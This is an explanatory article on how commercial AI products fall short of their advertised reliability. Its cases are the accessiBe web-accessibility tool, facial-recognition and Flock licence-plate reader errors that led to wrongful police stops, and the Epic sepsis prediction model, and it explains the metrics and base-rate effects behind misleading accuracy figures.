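# When AI systems do not perform as advertised: the gap between claimed and actual reliability

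## What performing as advertised means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system performs as advertised when its results in everyday use match what the seller said about how well it works, whether in advertisements, published test scores, manuals or contracts. Hospitals, police forces, law firms and small businesses act on these claims. When a system falls short of them, it may harm the buyer, or a patient or suspect who never saw the claims.

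The New York company accessiBe, for example, said that its tool accessWidget could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), technical criteria for making sites usable by people with disabilities. A dermatology practice in New York City paid $490 for a year's subscription in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. In January 2024 a blind person sued the practice, alleging that its site was still inaccessible, and that June the practice sued accessiBe. This account comes from LFLegal's *New Class Action Lawsuit against AccessiBe* (2024), which openly takes the practice's side.

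In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations about the same claim. The FTC alleged that the tool had not made all its users' sites compliant, and described the company's statements as "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated". accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility* reports that a US court dismissed an accessibility suit against another customer and cited the tool among the improvements to the site. A tool may help one customer in a lawsuit and still not do what its seller promised for every site.

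A system can also perform as advertised without being useful. A vendor (the company that makes or sells the system) can choose a weak specification, meet it in full and leave the buyer's problem unsolved, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues pointed out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). The deployer (the hospital, police force or firm that uses the system) needs to know the system's reliability, meaning how dependably it does its task in actual use, including how consistently and how predictably it fails. An advertised figure is evidence about reliability, but how good that evidence is depends on where the vendor made the claim, what the figure measures, who measured it, and what they tested the system on.

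### Where vendors make their claims

A marketing statement is the loosest kind of claim, since it seldom comes with a definition of success or a description of the test. People may also not recognise it as marketing. The FTC alleged, for example, that accessiBe had placed articles and reviews on other websites, formatted to look impartial, without disclosing its connection to the reviewers.

A benchmark score is more precise. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or an agreed scoring method, so anyone with access to the test can use it to compare two systems. But the score is narrow, because it describes a model's performance on those tasks, while the customer buys a product for other ones. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, cautions that problems may show up differently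 in a realistic setting. Even an informative evaluation of a model may therefore not be enough to support firm statements about the product.

Vendors also give performance figures in technical documents, including instructions for use, validation reports and the "model cards" that developers publish alongside a model. These documents may include the conditions attached to a figure, such as the version tested, the people in the test data and the threshold at which the system raises an alert. Claims of this kind are usually the most useful to a deployer, but probably the fewest people read them.

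A contractual warranty is a promise the buyer can enforce, so vendors word it carefully or leave it out. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid introduced facial recognition in its shops even though its first vendor had stated in writing that it did not guarantee the product's accuracy or reliability. The FTC, which quotes that statement, alleged that Rite Aid never asked whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy.

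The dispute over accessWidget shows how much a product's advertising can differ from its contract. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), a commentary on rulings by the federal court for the Southern District of New York (SDNY), describes both. Three businesses, including the dermatology practice, bought the tool because of claims that it would bring full compliance within 48 hours and protect them against lawsuits. The terms of service offered the product "as is", disclaimed all warranties and capped the company's liability at the greater of six months of fees or $50. For a $490 subscription, the cap would be $245.

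In March 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel held the businesses to those terms and dismissed most of their claims, including the one for breach of warranty. He let the breach of contract claim proceed. New York law does not let a company rely on a nominal liability cap if it was grossly negligent, and the complaint alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found compliance errors on nearly all the websites they examined, which was still unproven at the time of the ruling. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims whatever the contract says, but the warranty clause is a good place to start for a buyer who wants to know what a vendor will actually guarantee.

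### The basic measures

Many AI products sort cases into two categories, and most of the figures vendors quote for them come from one small table. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system screens 1,000 insurance claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, and flags the ones it classifies as fraud.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
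| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. The system was right about the 40 frauds it flagged and the 855 honest claims it let through, so its accuracy is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A false positive is an alert for a case that is not a true one. The system produces 95 false positives among the 950 honest claims, so its false positive rate is 10%.

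Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 135, or just under 30%. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common true cases are. The rarer true cases are, the larger the share of alerts that are false.

All these numbers correctly describe the same work. The vendor could truthfully advertise "almost 90% accurate", while the investigator who opens the alerts finds that seven in ten concern honest customers. An insurer needs the sensitivity to know how much fraud will go undetected, and the number of false positives to know how many customers it will wrongly accuse.

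Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the fraud software gives 30 flagged claims a 90% chance of being fraudulent. If it is well calibrated, about 27 of them will be. If only 15 are, the software is overconfident, and an investigator who trusts the 90% figure will be wrong half the time instead of the expected one time in ten. A system can be very accurate but poorly calibrated, and then its users cannot tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

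Some AI systems report percentages that measure something other than confidence. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old man from Fort Myers, in August 2024 after facial recognition software returned a "93 percent similarity score" for him. The crime had taken place more than 300 miles from his home, in a town he says he has never visited. A similarity score measures how closely two images match on the software's own scale, not the probability that they show the same person. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often matches with that score, from images of that quality, had been correct.

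A restaurant employee also picked Dillon out of a photo line-up. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, argues in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that this did not independently confirm the software's match. False matches tend to be lookalikes, so a witness comparing one with random filler photos will naturally choose the lookalike. This is the plaintiff's argument in a live lawsuit, but the logic is sound and applies well beyond police work. A second check adds little if the first error has already shaped what the checker looks at. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond before the prosecutor dropped the charges.

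### How a true figure can mislead

Test conditions are usually cleaner than those in real use. Developers can score a face-matching program on sharp portraits, and a police force may then give it a still from a surveillance camera, as in Dillon's case. The published score may be correct for the portraits, but they are easier to match than the images the police have.

The choice of metric can be just as misleading. A fraud detector that never raised an alert would be right about all 950 honest claims in the table and so score 95% for accuracy, higher than the system that does catch some fraud. One that flagged every claim would reach a sensitivity of 100%. Real systems fall between these extremes, and many let the operator adjust the alert threshold, which trades missed cases against false alarms. A vendor's sensitivity figure is therefore incomplete without the false positive rate at the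 same threshold.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 750 of the honest claims in the example came from one region and 200 from another, and that the system wrongly flagged 45 in the first and 50 in the second. The overall false positive rate is still 10%, but it is 6% in the first region and 25% in the second, so an honest claimant in the second region is about four times as likely to be wrongly accused. The FTC alleged a similar disparity at Rite Aid, saying that false positives were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. A company-wide figure would not have shown this disparity, and according to the agency, Rite Aid had not looked into accuracy at all before it deployed the technology.

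Figures also go out of date. Vendors replace models, change settings and add features, so a figure measured on last year's version may not hold for the current one. Likewise, a critical study of an old release can badly understate how well its successor performs. Performance can also drift while the software stays the same, because the users or the data have changed. Website owners, for example, add pages and pictures all the time, and the settlement with accessiBe accordingly bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its automated tools can ensure *continued* compliance.

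When a model is trained on large parts of the internet, its training data may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. A high score then partly measures memory. The score accurately records the model's answers but overstates how well it will do on new questions. Developers can search for overlaps or withhold test questions. A more reliable remedy is external validation, which tests the system on data from places or people other than those used to build it.

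A seller's own test figure can be accurate, and often only the seller has the access and money to produce one. But the seller chooses the data, the metric, when to stop testing and which results to publish. If the complaint against accessiBe is right, the company had test results that contradicted its advertising. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* also reports that when the three customers asked for help with their lawsuits, they received an audit report stating that the site complied, an assurance that the suit was invalid, and a referral to outside lawyers at their own expense.

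In a contrasting case from the same commentary, a blind plaintiff sued the eyewear retailer Moscot over barriers that he said had kept him from buying sunglasses on its website. Moscot asked Level Access, an accessibility firm it had worked with since 2023, to investigate every barrier in the complaint. The firm found that none of them stopped a screen-reader user from completing the purchase. Moscot fixed one minor fault, and the judge dismissed the case after the plaintiff offered no evidence in reply. Moscot was paying Level Access, so the firm was not disinterested. Its evidence was strong because it had checked the disputed task on the site in question and reported a result for each barrier, which the plaintiff could have contested.

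### The argument that AI debate assumes working products

In a 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers had largely skipped the question of whether AI products work. They opened with Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Debating whether such a system is transparent or treats groups equally leaves out the earlier question of whether it works.

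Raji and colleagues call this habit the functionality assumption, and they found it among critics of AI as well as its promoters. Auditors of hiring software concentrated on the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, and rarely mentioned whether anyone had validated the software's predictions. Researchers who studied the trade-off between fairness and accuracy assumed that the systems were accurate to begin with. A review of AI ethics guidelines had found few that acknowledged that a product might not work as advertised. The paper makes the same objection to fears of AI escaping human control, because people who fear that AI will work too well are assuming that it works. Raji and colleagues noted exceptions, notably the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on medical software, which strongly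 emphasise performance, and the draft EU AI Act's requirements for pre-market controls.

To describe the failures, the researchers used a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They kept cases in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with a cause of failure, met to merge and revise the tags, and repeated the process until they had four groups.

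Impossible tasks are those that no system could do. Some are impossible in concept, such as reading a person's character from their face, because the data has no plausible link to what is being predicted. Others are impossible in practice. Engineering failures come from a bad design, a faulty implementation or a missing safety feature. Post-deployment failures appear when a system in use meets unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks or unforeseen interactions. Communication failures occur when people are told about capabilities that are invented, exaggerated or misrepresented.

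The groups overlap. Based on the FTC's allegations, accessWidget belongs under communication, but its task was also impossible if no automated tool can make every website compliant. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, which reprints the taxonomy, also says that many engineering and post-deployment failures may happen because people misunderstand what a model can do and deploy it inappropriately as a result. It adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk from general-purpose AI.

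The taxonomy is a good catalogue of the ways AI products fail, but it cannot show how often they fail. The paper overreaches a little when it describes "a market saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products". That is a claim about frequency, and the 283 cases include only failures, so they could come from a market where most products are useless or from one where nearly all of them work. The list also omits some failures, because journalists miss those that no victim recognises as such. The same caution applies to the 15 wrongful arrests after false facial matches that the ACLU counts in the United States. They prove that the harm is real, but they do not show how many searches police ran or how many false matches detectives discarded.

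The cases are also old, the most recent dating from 2021, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The paper criticized commentators for overlooking the practical limits of large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, but much that those models could not do in 2022 is now routine. Some tasks in the paper's "impossible" category were merely impractical in 2021 and may be ordinary products today. More capable systems still could not judge character from a face, though, if faces carry no information about it.

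Raji and colleagues reasoned that a product that works has benefits and drawbacks to weigh, while one that does not work has no place on the market. This argument settles fewer cases as AI systems become more capable. It rules out a fraud detector that is no better than chance, but it does not settle what to do with a system that gives a good answer nineteen times out of twenty and whose twentieth answer looks just like the others. Such a system may be well worth having, but it also invites overreliance, which means acting on its output without the checking that its error rate calls for. Checking feels less natural as the system improves. A single success rate also does not fully describe such a system; researchers who study AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser, measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately.

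The question for a hospital or a police force in 2026 is usually how dependable a capable AI system is in one particular use, rather than whether AI works. That use includes the specific patients or photographs, the version now installed, and someone in a position to notice when the system is wrong.

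## Police licence-plate readers

A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and checks the text against a list of wanted vehicles. It makes a good first case because the task is simple and anyone can check the software's reading against the photograph. Police also act on the result within minutes, sometimes with their guns drawn.

Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the leading supplier in the United States. Its first customers were homeowners' associations. Its customers now include 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, according to *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management.

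### From photograph to alert

Flock Safety's cameras stand on roadside poles and photograph every passing vehicle. According to a company brochure, the cameras send their pictures to the cloud, where machine-learning software reads the characters on the plate, records which state issued it, and notes features such as the car's colour and make.

The system then compares the plate with one or more "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for. Some entries come from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database that includes stolen vehicles. Others come from missing-person alerts or from local officers who type in a plate. If the plate matches an entry, the system alerts nearby officers. Flock Safety (2025) tells customers that the NCIC list is updated at least every 24 hours and that officers can verify a match with their dispatcher.

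Each step can go wrong separately. The camera can miss the car, the software can misread a character, the list can include a car that is no longer wanted, and an officer can stop the driver without checking. Flock's best-known accuracy figures cover only the camera and the reading software.

### What Flock's figures count

Journalists have quoted Flock as claiming accuracy of 93%, 96% and 99%. At least two of these figures measure different things, but Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* treats such claims as a range, as if they were competing estimates of one quantity.

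Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents residents suing two cities over their cameras. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public-relations firm Red Banyan, traces the figure to a statement Flock made in litigation. The 93% counts whole plates, so it is the most relevant of the three figures to police, because one wrong character is enough to match the wrong car or miss the right one. The remaining 7% may include plates that the camera missed altogether.

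Flock claims to read more than 96% of licence-plate characters accurately "in optimal conditions", according to a July 2026 Business Insider report quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). Many US plates have seven characters. At 96% accuracy per character, if errors are independent, the chance of reading all seven correctly is 0.96 to the seventh power, or about 75%, so about one plate in four would contain at least one mistake.

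In practice, errors are probably not independent, because dirt or blur can spoil several characters on the same plate. When errors cluster like this, fewer plates contain any. If 96% of characters on seven-character plates are read correctly, the share of fully correct plates could in theory range from 72%, if every misread plate had exactly one wrong character, to 96%, if every misread plate had all its characters wrong.

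Flock's 93% falls within this range, but it is hard to reconcile with a character accuracy of exactly 96%. The average misread plate would have four of its seven characters wrong, while the errors that police describe typically involve one. A simpler explanation may be that character accuracy is higher than 96%, which the words "more than" allow. Software that read 99% of characters correctly would get about 93% of seven-character plates right.

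Flock's 99% figure might also come from this, but it is unclear what Flock meant by it. In *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, Hughes (2026) applied the figure to the 20 billion vehicles that Flock scans each month and arrived at 200 million mistakes. If the 99% refers to characters, almost 1.4 billion plates would be misread each month, nearly seven times as many.

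According to Red Banyan, Flock also claims to detect more than 98% of passing plates and to identify the issuing state correctly more than 97% of the time. Another 96% figure, from a study on Flock Safety's website, is for accuracy in counting vehicles rather than reading plates. The study compared the company's cameras with human annotators over six hours of traffic in June 2025.

Flock says on its website that only nine of every million alerts it sends to law enforcement are flagged as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify this figure, and even if it is true, it leaves out wrong alerts that nobody reports. Police in Roseville, California, found 1,011 wrong alerts in two years. At nine per million, Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts to produce that many.

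Independent tests could settle some of these questions, but testers have had trouble getting the equipment. According to Red Banyan, IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance products, says it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's hardware but the company blocked the purchase. IPVM reported that in March 2024 the ACLU named Flock as an example of a company refusing independent review. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* says that in a 2021 IPVM test, the cameras got the state wrong on about 10% of plates. Flock's current claim implies a rate of 3% or less, but the test is five years old, so it is weak evidence about today's cameras.

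### The Roseville review

The Roseville Police Department checked 1,427 alerts that licence-plate readers issued in 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%), and the other 416 were correct matches, according to the Business Insider report, which drew on hundreds of pages of police records.

In many of the errors, the software confused similar characters, for example by reading a 3 as a 2 or a 1 as a 4. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that it misread one local driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. A police supervisor joked about having memorised the number. A resident whose plate is one character away from a listed one can trigger an alert on every trip past a camera, so the 1,011 wrong alerts involved fewer than 1,011 drivers.

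The cameras also missed cars. Carscoops reports that supervisors' emails described repeated missed reads as well as "blatant misreads". A review of alerts cannot show how common the misses were, since a car the system misses generates no alert. Roseville's figures show that 29% of alerts were correct matches, but not what share of the wanted cars that passed the cameras triggered an alert. A Flock product manager told the department that he was writing code to detect missed cars automatically, so the company would no longer have to rely on customers to report them.

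Flock blamed the installation, saying that Roseville had asked for a "particularly unique deployment", with older hardware and cameras higher up and further from the traffic than the company usually recommends. The city had also pointed the cameras only at the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces. All this could well make plates harder to read, so Roseville's result may not hold for other cities. But Flock supplied the service under these conditions, and Roseville could infer little from a figure for optimal conditions about how well its own cameras would work.

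Flock also said that performance in Roseville had since improved significantly, but the police department disputed this. According to Red Banyan, a supervisor told the company that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in one week in April 2025 were wrong. One week is too short to establish a trend, and this one came more than a year before the press coverage, but it shows that the problem continued after the review.

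The city has kept the system. The Roseville Police Department calls the misread rate potentially "concerning" but says it applies only to automated alerts, not to searches of stored records for a car connected to a crime. It says searches are the more common use and have helped it find suspects in attempted homicides, armed robberies and burglaries. Misreads can still affect searches, because a detective who enters the correct plate may not find a photograph that the software filed under the wrong one. Flock also lets officers search by partial plate or by the car's appearance, which should recover some of those photographs.

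### How 93% and 71% can both be true

A licence-plate reader can read 93% of plates correctly and still be wrong in 71% of its alerts to police, because the 93% is a share of all passing plates and the 71% is a share of alerts only. Very few passing cars are wanted, so a small number of accidental matches can exceed the number of real ones.

The numbers in this example are assumed, except for Flock's 93%. Suppose the cameras read 1,000,000 plates, of which 100 belong to wanted cars. The software reads 93 of those correctly and alerts the police. It also misreads 7% of the other 999,900 plates, or about 70,000. If 1 in 300 of these misreadings happens to match a plate on the hotlist, the police also receive about 233 false alerts.

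| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted cars | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Other cars | 233 | 999,667 | 999,900 |
| Total | 326 | 999,674 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 326 alerts the police receive, 233 (71%) are wrong, even though an ordinary car has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of triggering a false alert on a single pass.

The 1 in 300 is the least certain number here, because it was chosen to reproduce Roseville's result. The real ratio depends on the length of the hotlist and how often the same wrongly flagged cars drive past. The example also does not show that Roseville's cameras achieved 93%. If Flock is right about the installation, they probably did worse.

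The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many cars are wanted and how accurately the software reads plates. With the other assumptions unchanged, 96% of alerts would be wrong if only 10 of the million cars were wanted, compared with 20% if 1,000 were. Two cities with identical cameras could therefore have very different shares of false alerts. With the original 100 wanted cars, software that read 99% of whole plates correctly would produce about 33 false alerts and 99 true ones, so a quarter of its alerts would be wrong. If it read 96% of characters correctly and its errors were independent, it would read 75% of whole plates correctly, and more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

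Real hit rates are also low. Red Banyan, which makes a similar argument with its own assumed numbers, cites Maryland data in which about 0.2% of reads produced any match. Most of those matches were for registration or emissions problems rather than serious crime.

A police force that wants to know how many of its alerts will be wrong has to test the system on its own roads, with its own hotlists. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) sensibly advises buyers to mount competing cameras side by side and test them in sunlight, darkness and rain, at different vehicle speeds and on different types of plate. But its testing criteria do not include the share of alerts that are correct, which is the number an officer most needs when deciding whether to stop a car.

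### Correct readings of cars that were not stolen

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined how the department used automatic licence-plate readers (ALPRs) in August and September 2025. The department's cameras made 210.5 million reads in those two months. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars, and 68 alerts led to 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hotlist but further investigation found that the car was not stolen, a problem that more accurate plate reading would not fix.

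One cause the audit gives is late updates, which can leave a car on a hotlist after police have recovered it. In its reply, quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the LAPD said such cases "generally" result from delays outside its control, for example when another police force or the car's owner is slow to clear a plate.

The lists themselves make such delays likely. An entry in California's state database stays there until the agency that made it removes it. Entries by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department also have no automatic expiry date, while plates that LAPD officers add by hand expire after three days. Even if police download a new copy of a list every day, it will still contain an outdated entry that nobody has removed.

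The Roseville case was an error of the model, such as reading a 9 as an 8. In Los Angeles, the software read the plates correctly, but the surrounding system failed because the cars were still on the list after their owners had got them back. A reading test would count all 161 of the Los Angeles cases as successes. A more accurate reader would make this kind of error slightly more common, because it would miss fewer of the recovered cars still on the list.

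For the same reason, the two cities' figures are not directly comparable. Roseville's 416 "correct matches" are alerts in which the plate matched the list, but some of those cars may no longer have been wanted. The Los Angeles audit does not count misreads, so it cannot show whether the readers there were more accurate than Roseville's.

Press accounts of the audit went further than its evidence. 404 Media wrote that the LAPD had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the audit says only that "subsequent investigations" cleared the cars, which could mean a traffic stop or a check on the computer in the police car. Some of the drivers may well have faced a stop, possibly an armed one, since the audit says officers often treat such alerts as high-risk, but it does not say how many were stopped.

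Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed a 32.3% error rate to Flock's cameras. The alert outcomes in the audit came from cameras that another company, Axon, had installed inside police cars. The 32.3% is 161 / (161 + 337), which leaves out every alert with any other outcome. Officers took no action, or recorded none, on 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that triggered alerts.

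No one could calculate a reliable error rate from these data. The Axon software lets officers choose only one outcome per alert and enters "no action taken" if they choose nothing. Officers in different cars at the same scene can record different outcomes for one incident. The audit's categories must also overlap, because the 1,182 alerts it counts as duplicate or incorrect entries, together with the 4,575, would otherwise leave only 154 plates for everything else, fewer than the 161 cars found not to be stolen. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General says that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did, and recommends that the department start recording stops properly.

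The LAPD let its agreement with Flock expire and said it would sign no new contracts before a full audit. The documented errors had come from Axon's cameras, but Security Management reports that the department also wanted to resolve concerns about data, privacy, security and sharing before using Flock again. More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras in 2026, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock that Fortune (2026) cited in August.

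### Between the alert and the stop

None of Roseville's 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. When an alert arrives, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist, then asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers who find the car must read the plate themselves and repeat the number to dispatch. They may stop the driver only after the department confirms an active criminal violation connected with the vehicle.

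Comparing the plate with the photograph catches misreads, and calling the other agency catches outdated entries. The same procedure could have prevented errors like those in Los Angeles, if the other agency knew the car had been found. LAPD policy is looser, requiring officers to "attempt" to verify an alert before a stop. TechSpot notes that California law does not require police to verify alerts, although Red Banyan lists four states that do: Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky.

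When officers skip these checks, they can end up pointing guns at innocent drivers. The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to stop, detain or jail innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers drew and pointed their guns before they realised the mistake. The group's list has since grown to 37 incidents, although that total includes Roseville, where police stopped nobody.

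Several of the cases began when a camera misread a single character on a plate. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Two months later in Morristown, Tennessee, a camera failed to distinguish the letter O from a zero, and police held a three-year-old girl's grandparents at gunpoint while she watched from the car. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, officers ordered a couple out of their SUV at gunpoint after another misread, leaving their six-week-old baby alone in the back seat. In each case, someone could have found the mistake before the stop by comparing the car's plate with the hotlist.

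Machine errors account for only about a third of the cases, however. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. In Hercules, California, in 2018, officers detained a driver and his brother at gunpoint because nobody had updated the hotlist after police recovered their rental car from an earlier theft. Vigilant, another manufacturer, made the reader. More recently, police repeatedly stopped three drivers in Colorado because officers had mistakenly put their plates on a Flock hotlist.

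In The Drive's *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*, a journalist describes how four police officers in Minnesota surrounded him and his wife over a $155,000 Range Rover because police 2,000 miles away had made a typing error. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, later told him that many things had gone wrong but that the biggest problem was the FBI's NCIC database. Langley said the database had no feedback loop and that Flock had tried to work around this with a feature it calls "suppression", meant for entries that a local agency knows to be resolved.

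Langley has a point about where such errors begin, but Flock sells alerts as well as readings, and an alert's accuracy also depends on the list behind it. In August 2026 the company announced new safeguards. Security Management lists seven, which mostly concern privacy, security and officers who misuse the database. One, for example, shortens the default storage period from 30 days to 7. None of the seven deals with misreads or outdated hotlists.

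The 27 cases do not show how often alerts lead to wrongful stops, and the ACLU's count of wrongful arrests after false facial matches has the same limitation. Police records would be a better source, but the Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly published its errors: Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by a Flock alert. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

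Careful checking also becomes harder as the number of alerts grows. Roseville's 1,427 alerts in two years averaged about two a day, which a dispatcher can manage. In Oakland, California, Flock's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to a police report described in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. More than 620,000 concerned stolen cars or plates. Officers reportedly left some of the stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because there were too many to handle.

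## A hospital alert for sepsis

A doctor who receives a computer alert for sepsis may need hours to learn whether it was right, whereas a dispatcher can check a licence-plate alert against a photograph in seconds.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million people in the United States develop it each year, and that at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for a hospice. Early treatment saves lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis has no definitive test and its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so software that detected it a few hours before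 doctors did could be very valuable.

Epic Systems sells software of this kind. More than half of US hospitals and health systems keep patients' charts in its main product, an electronic health record. Hundreds of hospitals had switched on the Epic Sepsis Model by 2021, when researchers at one of them published a test of how well it worked.

### How the score works

Epic built the first version from the records of three health systems. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each item in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. At most hospitals the software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

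Each hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The score is the estimated probability of sepsis in per cent, as Bennett, Russell and colleagues explain in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). A hospital with a threshold of 6 therefore gets an alert whenever the estimated risk reaches 6%, and should expect many false alerts even if the model's estimates are perfectly accurate.

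### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had not used Michigan's records to build the model, so this was an external validation. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

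The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly gets 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the AUC does not depend on which threshold a hospital chooses. It also does not measure how many alerts will be wrong.

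At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance. But only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

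Even some of the correct alerts were of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert might have helped about one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its timing differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

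Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Results from other hospitals suggest that the choice of definition matters. Bennett and colleagues, including an Epic employee, used billing codes at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUC of 0.73. They also found sepsis in 18% of stays, more than twice Michigan's share.

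Hospitals differ in many ways besides how they define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested the second version of Epic's model on a single set of 198,494 hospital visits. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor could therefore raise or lower the reported AUC by up to 0.09 just by changing the definition.

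The other difference was timing. When it developed the model, Epic had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which may be well after it begins.

Its inputs also included antibiotics, so the score partly reflected what doctors were already doing. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the score goes up. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it. A rain forecast based on counting open umbrellas would have the same flaw, since it would be accurate but useless to people who already knew it was raining.

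A sign of this problem appeared in Colorado two years before the Michigan study. The score there typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate measurement, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments there, which may explain part of the delay.

### Scores from before the doctors acted

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance came from doctors' own suspicions. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. The strictest test used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement.

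| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
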